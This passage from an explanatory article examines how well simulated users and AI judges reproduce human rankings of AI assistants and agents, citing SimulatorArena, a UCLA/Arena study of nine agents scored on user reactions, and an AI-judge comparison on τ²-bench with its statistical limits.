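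These figures may be somewhat too high. The researchers extracted each profile from the conversation whose rating the simulation then had to reproduce, so the profile may hint at how that conversation went. On the writing task, people also rated all the assistants similarly except two small models, which they rated lower, so a simulated user could get a fair correlation by recognizing that those two were bad. *SimulatorArena* has since become a common test for new methods. For example, *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that models trained to rate the assistant after each turn agreed better with the human ratings in *SimulatorArena* than prompted models did.

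The study by Zhou and colleagues of UCLA and Arena, a different team from the one at Carnegie Mellon, comes closer to tool-using agents and avoids role-playing. Its users had come to agents with their own projects. The researchers ranked nine agents by how users reacted to their work. For each conversation, a language model labeled the user's messages and added them up:

score = acceptances + stops − corrections − rejections.

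The researchers ranked nine agents using about 1,000 real sessions with each. Six kinds of simulated user then replayed 351 other sessions with the same agents, and the researchers compared each resulting ranking with the reference using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of agents in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The best result was 0.67, from the method Dou and colleagues developed. Nine agents make 36 pairs, so about 30 were in the right order and six were reversed. With the simulated user that most resembled people in its overall behavior, τ was 0.44, or about ten reversed pairs.

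One replay suggests why. A user had asked for a YouTube channel with a name, a logo, a description and a banner. One agent delivered the image files, and another only wrote prompts that the user could paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect". A simulated user that can't tell these results apart will favor weak agents, even if its messages sound natural. The reference ranking is also flawed because it relies on users' reactions, which may be a poor measure of whether the agent did the job.

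Two agents are most likely to swap ranks when their success rates are similar. Bodhwani and colleagues had an AI judge rate 25 agents on τ²-bench and compared its ranking with the one from the automatic reward. The correlation was 0.94, and 0.93 with a different model playing the customer. But when two agents' success rates were less than ten points apart, the judge rated the worse one higher 31% of the time, compared with under 1% for larger gaps. Both rankings came from simulated conversations, so this is not direct evidence about people. Still, a high overall correlation can hide errors in the comparisons that developers care about most, since more than half of the pairs among the stronger agents were less than ten points apart.

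The Carnegie Mellon team suggests that developers compare many agents in simulation, have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain, and report whether the ranking holds. This would catch a large reversal with a reasonable amount of human testing. With 100 human conversations per agent, however, two standard errors on the difference between two agents come to about 14 points, so a five-point lead in simulation would remain unconfirmed whichever agent did better with people.
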